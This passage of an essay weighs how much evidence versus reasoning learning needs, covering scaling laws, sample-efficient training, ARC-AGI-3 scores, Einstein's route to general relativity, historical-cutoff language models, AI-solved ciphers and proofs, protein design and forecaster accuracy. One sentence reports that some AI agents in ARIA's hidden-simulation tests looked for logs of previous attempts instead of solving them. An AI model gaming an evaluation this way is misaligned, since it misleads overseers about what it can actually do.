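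Patel tests this with a formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), usually called the Chinchilla paper after its best-known model:

loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, the second term is the error from having too small a model, and the third is the error from having too little data. Researchers find A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of many training runs.

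Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so a fixed amount of computation fixes the product of N and D. At the best split between them, making the model slightly larger and the data slightly smaller neither helps nor hurts. This happens when

α × (A ÷ N^α) = β × (B ÷ D^β)

The size term is then β/α times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term at all. It could therefore reach the same loss with less data, as long as its data term grew to no more than 1 + β/α times what it was before. Because that term shrinks in proportion to D^β, the amount of data can fall by a factor of

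(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

Besiroglu, Erdil and two colleagues found that the published constants were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), they recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots on a chart, fitted the formula again and got a much better match. The original team's fitting program had stopped too early. The correction hardly changes the answer here, and neither do constants from a more recent set of training runs by Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*:

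| Constants | α | β | Largest possible saving in data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla paper | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 8.5-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 7.1-fold |
| Qin and colleagues | 0.283 | 0.435 | 8.5-fold |

Patel's own figure is about ten. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which is close to the best way to split computation between model size and data. With the corrected constants, an infinitely large model would need about 190 billion tokens to match it, and a model with one parameter per brain synapse would need about 210 billion. So a brain-sized model would get nearly all the benefit of size but still need about a thousand times as many words as a person hears by adulthood.

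This argument is strong, but it depends on which model one starts from. Developers often train a small model on far more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models cost less to run. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, put current practice at around 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 for Chinchilla. By the corrected formula, an infinitely large model would need only about 80 billion tokens to match a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 14 trillion, a saving of more than 170-fold. Much of the apparent gap for such models therefore comes from a decision to save on running costs. Even so, 80 billion is 400 times a person's 200 million.

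Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. That is true for all three rows of the table, but not for all possible constants. If α and β were both 0.05, the formula would allow a saving of 2²⁰, or about a millionfold. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also found that the formula is unreliable for models much larger than those used to fit it, and this result extrapolates to an infinitely large model.

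The calculation fairly convincingly rules out size alone as the explanation for human learning, if brains respond to size as current models do. Patel concludes that people must be on a different curve. The essayist partly agrees, describing the brain as a huge network with a learning procedure suited to having little data. If the procedure matters as well as the size, the next question is how much data a better procedure can save.

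### Paying for data with computation

The simplest way for a model to learn more from limited text is to train on it repeatedly. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work showing that up to about four passes are nearly as good as new text, and that the benefit fades quickly after that.

Kim and colleagues asked how well a model could learn from 200 million tokens of web text, about Patel's estimate for a person, if computation were unlimited. The usual approach of using a bigger model and making more passes through the text soon made results worse, because models began to memorise the text instead of learning from it. One with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. Pulling the parameters towards zero up to 30 times more strongly than usual fixed this, and larger models were then consistently better. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions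 worked better still. Averaging three 300-million-parameter models beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

Extrapolating to unlimited computation, Kim and colleagues estimate that the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much data to match these methods combined. They also trained one small model to imitate eight, and it kept 83% of the benefit. This fits the LessWrong essayist's view that a trained model can be much smaller than the system that produced it. In a separate test on mathematical text, models already trained on other text did better with 4 billion tokens than ordinary training did with 73 billion, which Kim and colleagues count as a 17.5-fold saving in data.

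In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) took inspiration from Solomonoff induction. They collected many models that fit the same 100 million tokens in different ways, rather than perfecting one, and weighted them by how well they predicted other text. To limit the computation, they repeatedly moved a trained model away from its current solution, trained it until it reached a different one, and saved a copy each time. They also trained each new copy on the predictions of the previous one.

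After 256 passes over the text, this method did as well as a standard baseline would with about 12 times as much data. After 960 passes, that multiple was 12.9. Nearly four times the computation had raised it by less than a tenth, so more passes alone won't close a gap of thousands of times.

Even these savings may not hold in large models. Kim and colleagues predict that theirs will hold as the amount of data grows, but Qin and colleagues found that extra passes over the same text help less as models get larger and have more text per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, their formula implies that endless rereading is worth at most five times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and at most 1.6 times for one with 70 billion. The second figure is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 600 million parameters.

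Models can also write training data. In synthetic bootstrapped pretraining, which Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025, software finds pairs of related documents in a collection, and a model learns to write one from the other. It then writes new documents to train a second model. According to the LessWrong essay, this achieved up to about 60% of the improvement that came from 20 times as much original text. The new documents draw out connections between existing documents that ordinary training tends to miss, without adding new facts about the world.

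The most impressive savings in data come from programs that learn to simulate their environment. Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap published in 2025, learned to predict the effects of actions in the building game *Minecraft* from about 2,500 hours of video of people playing, then practised inside its own predictions. It learned to find diamonds, a task that takes thousands of steps, without playing the real game, and it outperformed earlier programs that had used 100 times as much data. It needed the players' keystrokes for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what actions do.

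EfficientZero V2 (2024) plans ahead with a similar internal model and re-examines its old experience as it improves. After about two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its median score was 1.29 times the human baseline. It beat the human baseline on 15 of the games, mostly fast ones with frequent rewards, but scored about 100 in the detective game *Private Eye*, where people score nearly 70,000.

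Byrnes objects to leaving imagined practice out of comparisons between machines and people. His example is AlphaZero, which learned from some 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it needed only 100 real games and could simulate the rest, he would still consider the 40 million important. People don't have time to imagine millions of games, and they stop paying attention to the world while they daydream.

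This is a fair objection to saying that such programs learn as people do, but it doesn't count against the claim about evidence, because an imagined game is computation and gives the program no new information about the world. A mind that needed 100 real games and 40 million imaginary ones would use very little evidence and a great deal of computation. The LessWrong essayist expects most remaining improvements to reduce the need for evidence by using more computation in this way, and therefore doubts Byrnes's view that one gaming card could even train a human-level mind from scratch.

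### Learning a new game in fewer moves than people

In 2026, AI models overtook people on the best-known test of how little experience a learner needs. The test, the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, puts a player into a simple game on a grid of coloured squares without explaining the controls, rules or goal. The score depends on how many actions the player takes, and thinking does not count against it. In an example from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a person completes a level in 10 actions and an AI takes 100. The AI is a tenth as efficient as the person, and its score is the square of that, 1%.

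OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3 in early July 2026, GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, and GPT-6.2 reached 100% in November, according to ARC Prize's results page. Models from Google and Anthropic are now above 97%. The organisers had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the strongest GPT-6 model used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines learned to finish the games.

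The result depends heavily on memory. GPT-6 Astra scored at most 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its private reasoning between moves. With notes alone, more reasoning generally helped. Going from the "low" setting to the maximum raised the score from 17.5% to 62.7% and cut the cost from $38,000 to $26,000. But with reasoning turned off, the model scored 35.2%, higher than at "low". It wrote its notes in its own algebra-like notation, with short formulas for where each object was and what each control did.

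This is evidence that a machine can learn something unfamiliar from fewer observations than people need. It also weakens Patel's argument from June that models remain inefficient at learning new things even after their initial training. But the model had already trained on vastly more text than the players had ever read. The organisers paid people for their time and for each game they completed, so players had little reason to limit their moves. The games are also small and perfectly predictable, as ARC Prize acknowledges, and nothing in them resembles learning a trade over several years.

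Systems can also score well with much less computation. A separate contest required systems to run offline on one graphics processor for up to nine hours, according to *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%.

### A child's experience and no more

Byrnes describes a test that would allow for prior knowledge. A general learning algorithm would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then get 30 hours of driving practice. He says no existing algorithm could then drive as well as a person. If one could, he says, someone would have done it already, because it would be much easier than what Tesla and Waymo do. The essayist agrees that some ideas are still missing but thinks model size is also part of the obstacle, and gives a 60% chance that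 a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

A stricter version would give the learner only what one child sees, hears and does, but nobody has such a record. Frank notes that the best collection of conversations with children is too small to train a large language model, and that collections with video are smaller still. Researchers have tried to fill the gap with children's stories written by a large model, but a learner trained on those would inherit some of what that model had learned from trillions of words. Even a complete recording wouldn't let the learner choose what to pick up or ask about, as children do. For that, it would need a body, or at least a convincing simulated one, and adults willing to talk to it.

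If that learner grew up to reason about as well as a person, the gap would be due to the method of learning, and the computation it used would show how much was needed to make up for having less data. If it failed, researchers could add inborn ideas one at a time, such as an expectation that objects persist or a preference for novelty, and see which made the difference. They could also raise a second learner without vision. If it did nearly as well, that would support Patel and Byrnes, and no one would have to agree on how many bits pass through the eye.

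Some parts of the dispute could be settled much sooner. Training far larger models on 200 million words would show whether the benefit of size stops at about eightfold. Repeating Kim and colleagues' experiments with a thousand times as much text would test whether their fivefold saving holds. People and models could also play the same new games with all familiar cues removed, as Dubey's players did, so that neither could rely much on what they had learned elsewhere.

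## What has been discovered from evidence already in hand

If better reasoning can replace most observations, existing records should contain enough evidence for new discoveries. General relativity is the most famous candidate for such a discovery. Einstein began work on it in 1907 and published the final equations in November 1915, more than three years before Eddington's expeditions. He had nearly the same observations in 1915 as in 1907.

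### Einstein between 1907 and 1915

All bodies fall at the same rate, which means that inertial mass (how hard an object is to accelerate) equals gravitational mass (how strongly gravity pulls on it). Zahavy (2026) notes in *LLMs can't jump* that Newton had checked this equality to one part in a thousand with pendulums and that Loránd Eötvös later reached one part in a billion. Einstein also had special relativity, which he had published in 1905 and which rested on decades of experiments with light and electricity. Under special relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, whereas Newton's gravity acts instantly at any distance. Newton's law still predicted the planets' motions almost perfectly. The only known exception was Mercury, whose orbit turned by 43 arcseconds a century more than the law predicted, and astronomers suspected an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan.

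According to *What was Einstein's Principle of Equivalence?* (Norton, 1985), Einstein became convinced in October and November 1907 that the equality of inertial and gravitational mass was the key to extending relativity to accelerated motion. Someone falling from a roof feels no weight, and anything they let go of stays beside them. Someone in a closed box that a rocket pulls through empty space at a constant acceleration sees dropped objects hit the floor just as they do on Earth. Einstein proposed the principle of equivalence, which holds that no experiment inside a small box can distinguish gravity from acceleration. A beam of light crossing the accelerating box would seem to curve downwards, so gravity should bend light too, which nobody had observed.

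Einstein also reached wrong conclusions by argument. In 1911 he predicted that starlight grazing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds, about half the correct amount, because he hadn't yet allowed for the curvature of space. German astronomers went to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of 1914, but the First World War stopped them. In the winter of 1912–13, Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann wrote down equations very close to the right ones, but dropped them because they didn't seem to give Newton's law where gravity is weak. As Zahavy explains, their mistake was in what they assumed about weak, unchanging gravity.

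The equations they published in 1913 instead, known as the *Entwurf* (German for "outline"), worked only with certain coordinates, or ways of labelling points in space and time. Einstein had wanted laws that keep their form under any labelling. *Einstein's quest for general relativity, 1907–1920* describes the ingenious argument he then devised that such laws were unacceptable. If a region of space contains no matter and any labelling is allowed, one can relabel the points inside that region alone and get a second description of its gravity, although the matter outside hasn't changed. Einstein took this to mean that matter would fail to determine gravity. But both descriptions are of the same situation, with different labels. Einstein later explained the delay by saying that people find it hard to stop thinking of coordinates as having a direct physical meaning (quoted in Crawford, 2015,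 *The 'hole argument' and the genesis of general relativity*).

Einstein soon had evidence against the 1913 equations as well. He and another friend, Michele Besso, calculated that the equations accounted for only 18 of Mercury's 43 arcseconds, but he kept the theory for two more years. In November 1915 he submitted four papers in four weeks. The first replaced the 1913 equations, the second relied on a speculative idea about matter, the third derived Mercury's 43 arcseconds, and the fourth gave the final equations (Janssen and Renn, 2015, *Arch and scaffold*). In old age Einstein often said he had found the final equations by choosing the most natural mathematics. Janssen and Renn conclude from his papers and letters that he had built them using the failed equations as a scaffold, guided throughout by physical requirements such as the conservation of energy.

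This history partly supports the claim that a more capable mind could reach the same conclusions with less evidence. Einstein's notebook nearly contained the right equations by early 1913, and no observation from the next three years helped him much. A better reasoner could have avoided his mistakes and finished sooner with the same evidence. It is harder to say whether it could have succeeded with far less evidence.

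If inertial and gravitational mass were unrelated properties whose ratio could differ between materials by anything up to 100%, the chance of their agreeing to one part in a billion would be about one in a billion. Eötvös's result therefore gave about 30 bits of evidence that the two masses are equal, and Newton's pendulums had given about ten. Einstein later recalled that he had not seriously doubted the equality even before he heard of Eötvös's work, so ten bits may have been enough for him. But a follower of Newton could assume that the masses are equal, and then this evidence would not favour Einstein's theory over Newton's.

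Special relativity and the fact that all objects fall at the same rate didn't single out Einstein's theory either. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory that was consistent with both. It predicted that light doesn't bend, and that Mercury's orbit drifts about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. Until 1919, Mercury's orbit was the main evidence against the theory, and a hidden planet could have explained that orbit. The observed drift is so slow that astronomers needed more than a century of records to measure it, and they couldn't have replaced those records with more thought.

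### Papers that nobody had read together

Some discoveries can be made by connecting two sets of known facts, without a new theory. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, made one in *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986). In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up. Medical papers on the syndrome reported that patients' blood tended to be thick, with platelets that clumped easily. Papers on diet reported that fish oil made blood thinner, reduced clumping and relaxed blood vessels. The two groups of papers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings, without a laboratory or patients of his own, and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

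In a small controlled trial reported in 1989, fish oil delayed attacks in patients who had Raynaud's alone, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease. Swanson had picked out fish oil from thousands of conceivable treatments as worth testing, but his reading couldn't show which patients would benefit.

This is good evidence that libraries contain discoveries nobody has noticed. A collection of a million papers has about 500 billion pairs of papers. No group of people could check them all, but a machine might check a useful share. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) mentions hypotheses from Co-Scientist, Google's AI research system, that led to predictions laboratories confirmed. But those predictions were selected, so they don't show how many such hypotheses fail.

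### Training a model on old books

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested training a language model only on what people knew by 1911, then seeing whether it could find Einstein's theory of general relativity. Zhang (2026) reports the suggestion in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper article on such experiments.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds, because Einstein published the principle of equivalence in 1907 and the model could read about it. A 1906 cutoff would better test whether a machine could think of the principle itself.

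In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026) propose extending the idea to other breakthroughs, such as evolution and quantum mechanics. A system could ask for experiments, but its examiners would refuse any that were impossible at the time of the original breakthrough. This would let the examiners count how many observations the system needed.

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has tried something like Hassabis's test with text from before 1900. His model card, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, describes a model with 3.29 billion parameters. Hla trained it on general text, then on old physics texts, then on examples of following instructions, and finally by trial and error on discovery problems. Zhang reports that Hla gave the model descriptions of observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The energy of each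 electron depends on the light's colour, not its brightness. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light comes in separate packets, or quanta.

The model once answered that light breaks up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea. But it never developed this idea, and it usually failed, producing plausible sentences in the style of old physics books. It failed on relativity even though Hla had described Einstein's box to it. The answer about pulses is weak evidence of insight, because Newton had argued that light consists of particles and nineteenth-century books discuss his view. The training data for Hla's standard base model also included some text from after 1900, so he trained a separate version without it.

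Keeping later knowledge out of a model is hard. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, but it could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get in through misdated documents and modern introductions to old books. Levine and colleagues also used current AI models to judge and polish the model's answers, which introduced modern habits. A single page from a later textbook could give such a model the equations it is supposed to discover.

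Researchers can at least check whether later text has leaked into a historical model's training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) asked several historical models about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, since a correct answer about an event after a model's cutoff suggests a leak. Researchers can also test AI on invented worlds that it can't have read about. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, has AI agents work out the rules of hidden simulations. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead.

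The 1930 model shows a little of the ability these tests measure. Its training text contained nothing about digital computers, but after seeing a few example programs in the language Python, it sometimes wrote correct ones itself, all of them simple. For example, given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

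Failures by such models hardly count against the evidence claim. The 1930 model took about 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, about a fifteenth as much as GPT-3 in 2020. Much of its text was also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on raw scans learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. If someone who accepts the evidence claim gives a model this weak a 99% chance of failing to arrive at relativity, and someone who rejects the claim gives it a 99.9% chance, then its failure provides about a hundredth of a bit of evidence against the claim.

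### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

A shortage of data can't explain every failure. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems (20 billion tokens). Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched its answers.

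The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, all nonsense. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, not on distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a simple method the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They also gave three leading chatbots of 2025 the positions of a planet and the force at 10 of 450 moments, without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other moments were poor, although the chatbots had certainly read about Newton's law.

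Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate labels, so at first it treated neighbouring positions as unrelated. They used ordinary numbers instead, and added small errors during training so that the model learned to correct its own errors. Then they varied how much of the past the model could use.

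| Earlier positions the model could use | How well its internal numbers matched the force | How well they matched the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given 100 positions of a planet, the model fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued the curve, roughly as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century. Given only two, it had to compute the force, as Newton did. Two are enough because, over a short step, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current and previous ones.

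The simulated orbits fit both ellipses and Newton's force law, and an assumption about how far back to look determined which one the model learned. Liu and colleagues chose that assumption knowing the answer. A machine that lacked this knowledge and selected models only by their predictions would probably have kept the ellipses, because the model with the longer memory learned them and predicted more accurately. A planet passing between two stars would distinguish the two descriptions, since its path is no longer an ellipse but the force law still holds. The network also didn't produce Newton's law in written form, and people found the force inside it because they knew what to look for.

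Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* that early programs for physics searched for equations, while many of the best-known recent programs, such as those that predict weather or protein shapes, make excellent predictions without offering a theory. Their table of discoveries by people and by AI has only a question mark in the box for new mathematical frameworks from AI.

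### Whether language models can make Einstein's jump

Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind thinks language models lack abduction, the ability to invent an explanation for a surprising fact. He contrasts it with induction, which generalises from many cases, and deduction, which works out what follows from given premises. Einstein drew scientific discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deductions that scientists check against experience. Zahavy argues that language models can do induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

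Zahavy points out that general relativity wasn't a summary of data. Newton's theory made almost no errors, so a program trained to reduce its errors had nothing to push it towards curved space and might well have added a hypothetical planet, Vulcan, instead. Einstein reached the principle of equivalence by imagining how it would feel to be in a closed box. A language model has no body and has never felt a fall, so on this account it has words about gravity but no experience to connect them to. Zahavy proposes giving it a simulated world to act in. He grants that a modern model could plausibly derive the theory once someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions.

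If Zahavy is right that Einstein had very little data to work from, that supports the claim that a more capable mind needs less evidence, even though he doubts that today's machines can do the same. His case for a permanent limit on machines is weaker. Almost everyone alive in 1907 knew how it felt to fall, so the feeling can't explain why Einstein alone had the idea. Other people were also working from the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, a published fact that a language model can read about as easily as they could. Zahavy also thinks an AI might notice that Newton's gravity conflicts with special relativity, in which case it wouldn't need prediction errors to know that something was wrong.

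Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, report a reply to Zahavy that Richard Feynman later derived the same equations largely by deduction from special relativity and quantum theory. Feynman already knew the equations and used physics that didn't exist in 1907, so his derivation shows only that they can be reached without imagining falling.

Balani and Panda offer Max Planck as a counterexample of their own. In 1900 he proposed that matter exchanges energy with light in separate amounts. They say that neither bodily experience nor data suggested this idea to him, and that the existing theory predicted infinite energy. Their point about bodily experience is convincing, but Planck did have relevant data. He had just fitted a formula to new laboratory measurements and was looking for a way to derive it. Shalyt and colleagues group that formula with Kepler's laws as equations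 that matched the data before anyone could explain them.

Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, argues that some jumps consist of recognising that two familiar things are the same, and that a good diagram can be enough for this. In Farmer's example, a model saw a figure from research on gravitational waves, proposed that its central mathematical structure was equivalent to one astronomers use to map mass from distorted images of galaxies, and then checked the idea. Farmer says this single case can refute the claim that models can never make such jumps, but doesn't show that they make them often.

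Newer results have also weakened Zahavy's argument. He accepts that ARC puzzles test the leap from a few examples to a hidden rule, but says they leave out learning by acting on the world. ARC-AGI-3 requires this, and the best models now need fewer moves in its games than most people. A coloured grid is much simpler than nature, so a model could master these games and still be unable to find a law like Einstein's. But these results make it hard to believe that language models can't invent explanations at all.

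### Ciphers and proofs

Reasoning alone has been enough when the record contains the whole answer. The news agency AFP reported in *'Mixed feelings'* (2026) that people using general-purpose AI models solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. The engineer Carter Church used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped crack most of them since mid-September.

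Claude Shannon showed in 1949 how much text a codebreaker needs to solve a cipher. A cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so identifying the right one takes about 88 bits of information. Because English is predictable, each letter of the encrypted message provides about 3.2 bits of information about the key. About 28 letters are therefore enough, and a 500-letter message contains about 18 times the evidence needed. Diplomats and generals often used harder ciphers, in which hundreds of numbers stood for syllables and names, and these need longer messages. If a message is too short, several readings fit it equally well and no codebreaker can choose between them. If it is long enough, the archived message already contains the evidence needed to solve it, and a codebreaker can recognise the right key without an experiment because wrong keys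 produce gibberish.

Mathematics needs no observations. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the most famous problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow obeying them can speed up without limit. OpenAI published a solution in September 2026. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that speeds can become infinite when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

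If all the agents ran the whole time, they ran for a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years of continuous work. The proof used no new evidence but an enormous amount of computation. The same is true of the ciphers on a smaller scale, since the letters hadn't changed but people or computers had to search for the solutions. Neither case supports the claim about hardware.

These successes are relevant to Einstein's jump. With the same effort, 10,000 agents could each spend 88 hours working out the consequences of a different physical principle. If one of those were the equivalence principle, finding general relativity would depend mostly on deduction, which Zahavy thinks machines can do. Nobody knows whether a machine could include that principle in its list of 10,000 without already knowing the answer.

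Zhang also reports that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, one of the researchers who trained the model on orbits, called this a genuine conceptual advance. He said the AI had introduced some small new abstractions instead of searching by brute force. But he said it had still combined ideas already in the mathematical literature, which makes the result closer to Swanson's achievement than to Einstein's.

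A proof about equations also can't show that the equations describe the world. Water consists of molecules, so its speed can't become infinite. Only measurements can show where the Navier–Stokes equations stop being accurate.

### Where experiment still decided

*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) showed that the models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Each protein was meant to bind, or stick, to a chosen target. Specialised biology models helped to supply sequences and choose candidates. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets, but only about one in nine designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

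That still saves a remarkable number of experiments. In 2001, Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak estimated that about one random protein in 10¹¹ binds to ATP, a small molecule that cells use for energy. If OpenAI's targets were about as hard to bind, raising the chance that a protein binds its target from one in 10¹¹ to 11% took roughly 33 bits of information, which came from reasoning and from what biologists had already learned about proteins. Going from 11% to 50% would take only about three more bits, and going from 11% to 99% would take about ten.

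But those last few bits had to come from the laboratory. The models' reasoning didn't identify which 11% of the designs would succeed. If it had, OpenAI could have tested only those. If each design independently had an 11% chance of success, a team would need to make about 26 to have a 95% chance of at least one success. This matches Yudkowsky's view that most of the evidence goes into finding a candidate, but it shows why laboratory tests may be unavoidable even when little uncertainty remains.

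Drugs take much longer to test. On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine, which uses AI to find drugs, gave the first patient a dose in its final-stage trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. In the announcement, *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026), the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. In an earlier trial with 71 patients, those on the highest daily dose could breathe out an average of about 98 millilitres more after 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost about 20. Because the groups were small, their margins of error overlapped, so the company needs more patients as well as more time.

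### Results that would count most

The strongest support for the evidence claim would be a new law of nature that a machine found in existing records and a later experiment confirmed. The answer could not have leaked to the machine, because nobody knew it. For example, if a machine used old telescope data to work out the mass of a dark matter particle, and physicists then detected a particle with that mass, the data must have contained far more information than people had extracted.

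A machine that found general relativity from text written before 1907 would have had about as much evidence as Einstein. Researchers could test whether it could succeed with less by removing parts of the record and running it again. They might remove the observations of Mercury's orbit first, then Eötvös's measurements, then most of the planetary tables. If the machine stopped ranking Einstein's theory above Nordström's after a removal, that would show which observations it needed.

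The strongest result against the evidence claim would be a proof that several equally simple theories fit all the records equally well. A machine's failure would count for much less, unless the machine was as capable as today's best models, had clean records and plenty of computation, and succeeded as soon as it received one more measurement.

Nobody can yet train a machine that capable on old text alone. Levine and colleagues think they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical writing, enough to train a model about as good as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Today's leading models have trained on at least ten times as much.

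## How much better reasoning improves forecasts

Forecasters can't look up the answer to a question about the future. Researchers can ask thousands of people and machines whether a treaty will pass by June, let them all read the same news, and score their forecasts in July. If some forecasters are consistently more accurate than others, the difference must come largely from how they use public information.

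### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Suppose an ideal reasoner with all the public evidence would give an event a probability of q. Someone who gives it a probability of p can expect to score

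expected Brier score = q × (1 − q) + (p − q)²

If q is 30% and the forecaster says 50%, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.04 = 0.25. Better reasoning can remove the 0.04, but only more evidence can reduce the 0.21. Nobody knows q for a real question, so researchers compare forecasters with one another.

### What makes superforecasters better

IARPA, a research agency that serves US intelligence, sponsored a forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers took part through the Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers. They answered questions such as whether Serbia would become an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. Each year the organisers named the most accurate 2% "superforecasters" and let them work together in teams the following year.

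*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers, 2021) later analysed the results, comparing forecasts made 30 days before the outcome. On 140 questions, superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08 (lower is better), while untrained volunteers working alone averaged 0.19. About a fifth of the changes the questions asked about took place, so answering 20% every time would have scored about 0.16, better than the untrained volunteers.

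Satopää and colleagues built a three-part model to explain the gap. They illustrate it with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads.

| Forecaster | Forecast | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that the coin is fair | 25% | 0.188 |
| Has seen the first toss (more information) | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Wrongly thinks heads comes up 60% of the time (bias) | 36% | 0.200 |
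| Mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one (noise) | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

Bias pushes forecasts in one direction, while noise moves them up and down for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In this game, reacting to an irrelevant toss hurts a forecast as much as seeing a relevant one helps it.

The model estimates all three quantities from the pattern of forecasts across many questions. An information level of 1 would mean omniscience, and an ideal forecaster would have no bias or noise.

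| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters | Share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 | 50% |
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 | 32% |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 | 17% |

The effect of removing noise depends on how much bias and information a forecaster has, so Satopää and colleagues averaged the effects over every order in which noise, bias and information could change. The shares are approximate, since the model implies that superforecasters would score 47% lower than untrained individuals, but they actually scored 58% lower.

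About four-fifths of the improvement came from removing errors, which takes no extra facts. The remaining fifth need not have come from extra data either, since everyone could read the same news and superforecasters may have learned more from it. This is good evidence that most people waste much of what they know, but weaker evidence about how much the best reasoners waste. The comparison also mixes several causes, because superforecasters were selected for accuracy and had training and teammates.

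A randomised comparison within the tournament isolates one of them. Volunteers who took a tutorial on probability scored 0.19, compared with 0.21 for those who didn't. The tutorial reduced noise, but it had no detectable effect on information and hardly any on bias.

Computation can also reduce noise. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää and colleagues found that averaging many people's forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. If the errors were independent, averaging four untrained judgments would cut the noise from 1.02 to about 0.26, slightly below the superforecasters' level. A machine can answer a question many times and average the answers, though it may make the same mistakes each time.

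### Machines against the best human forecasters

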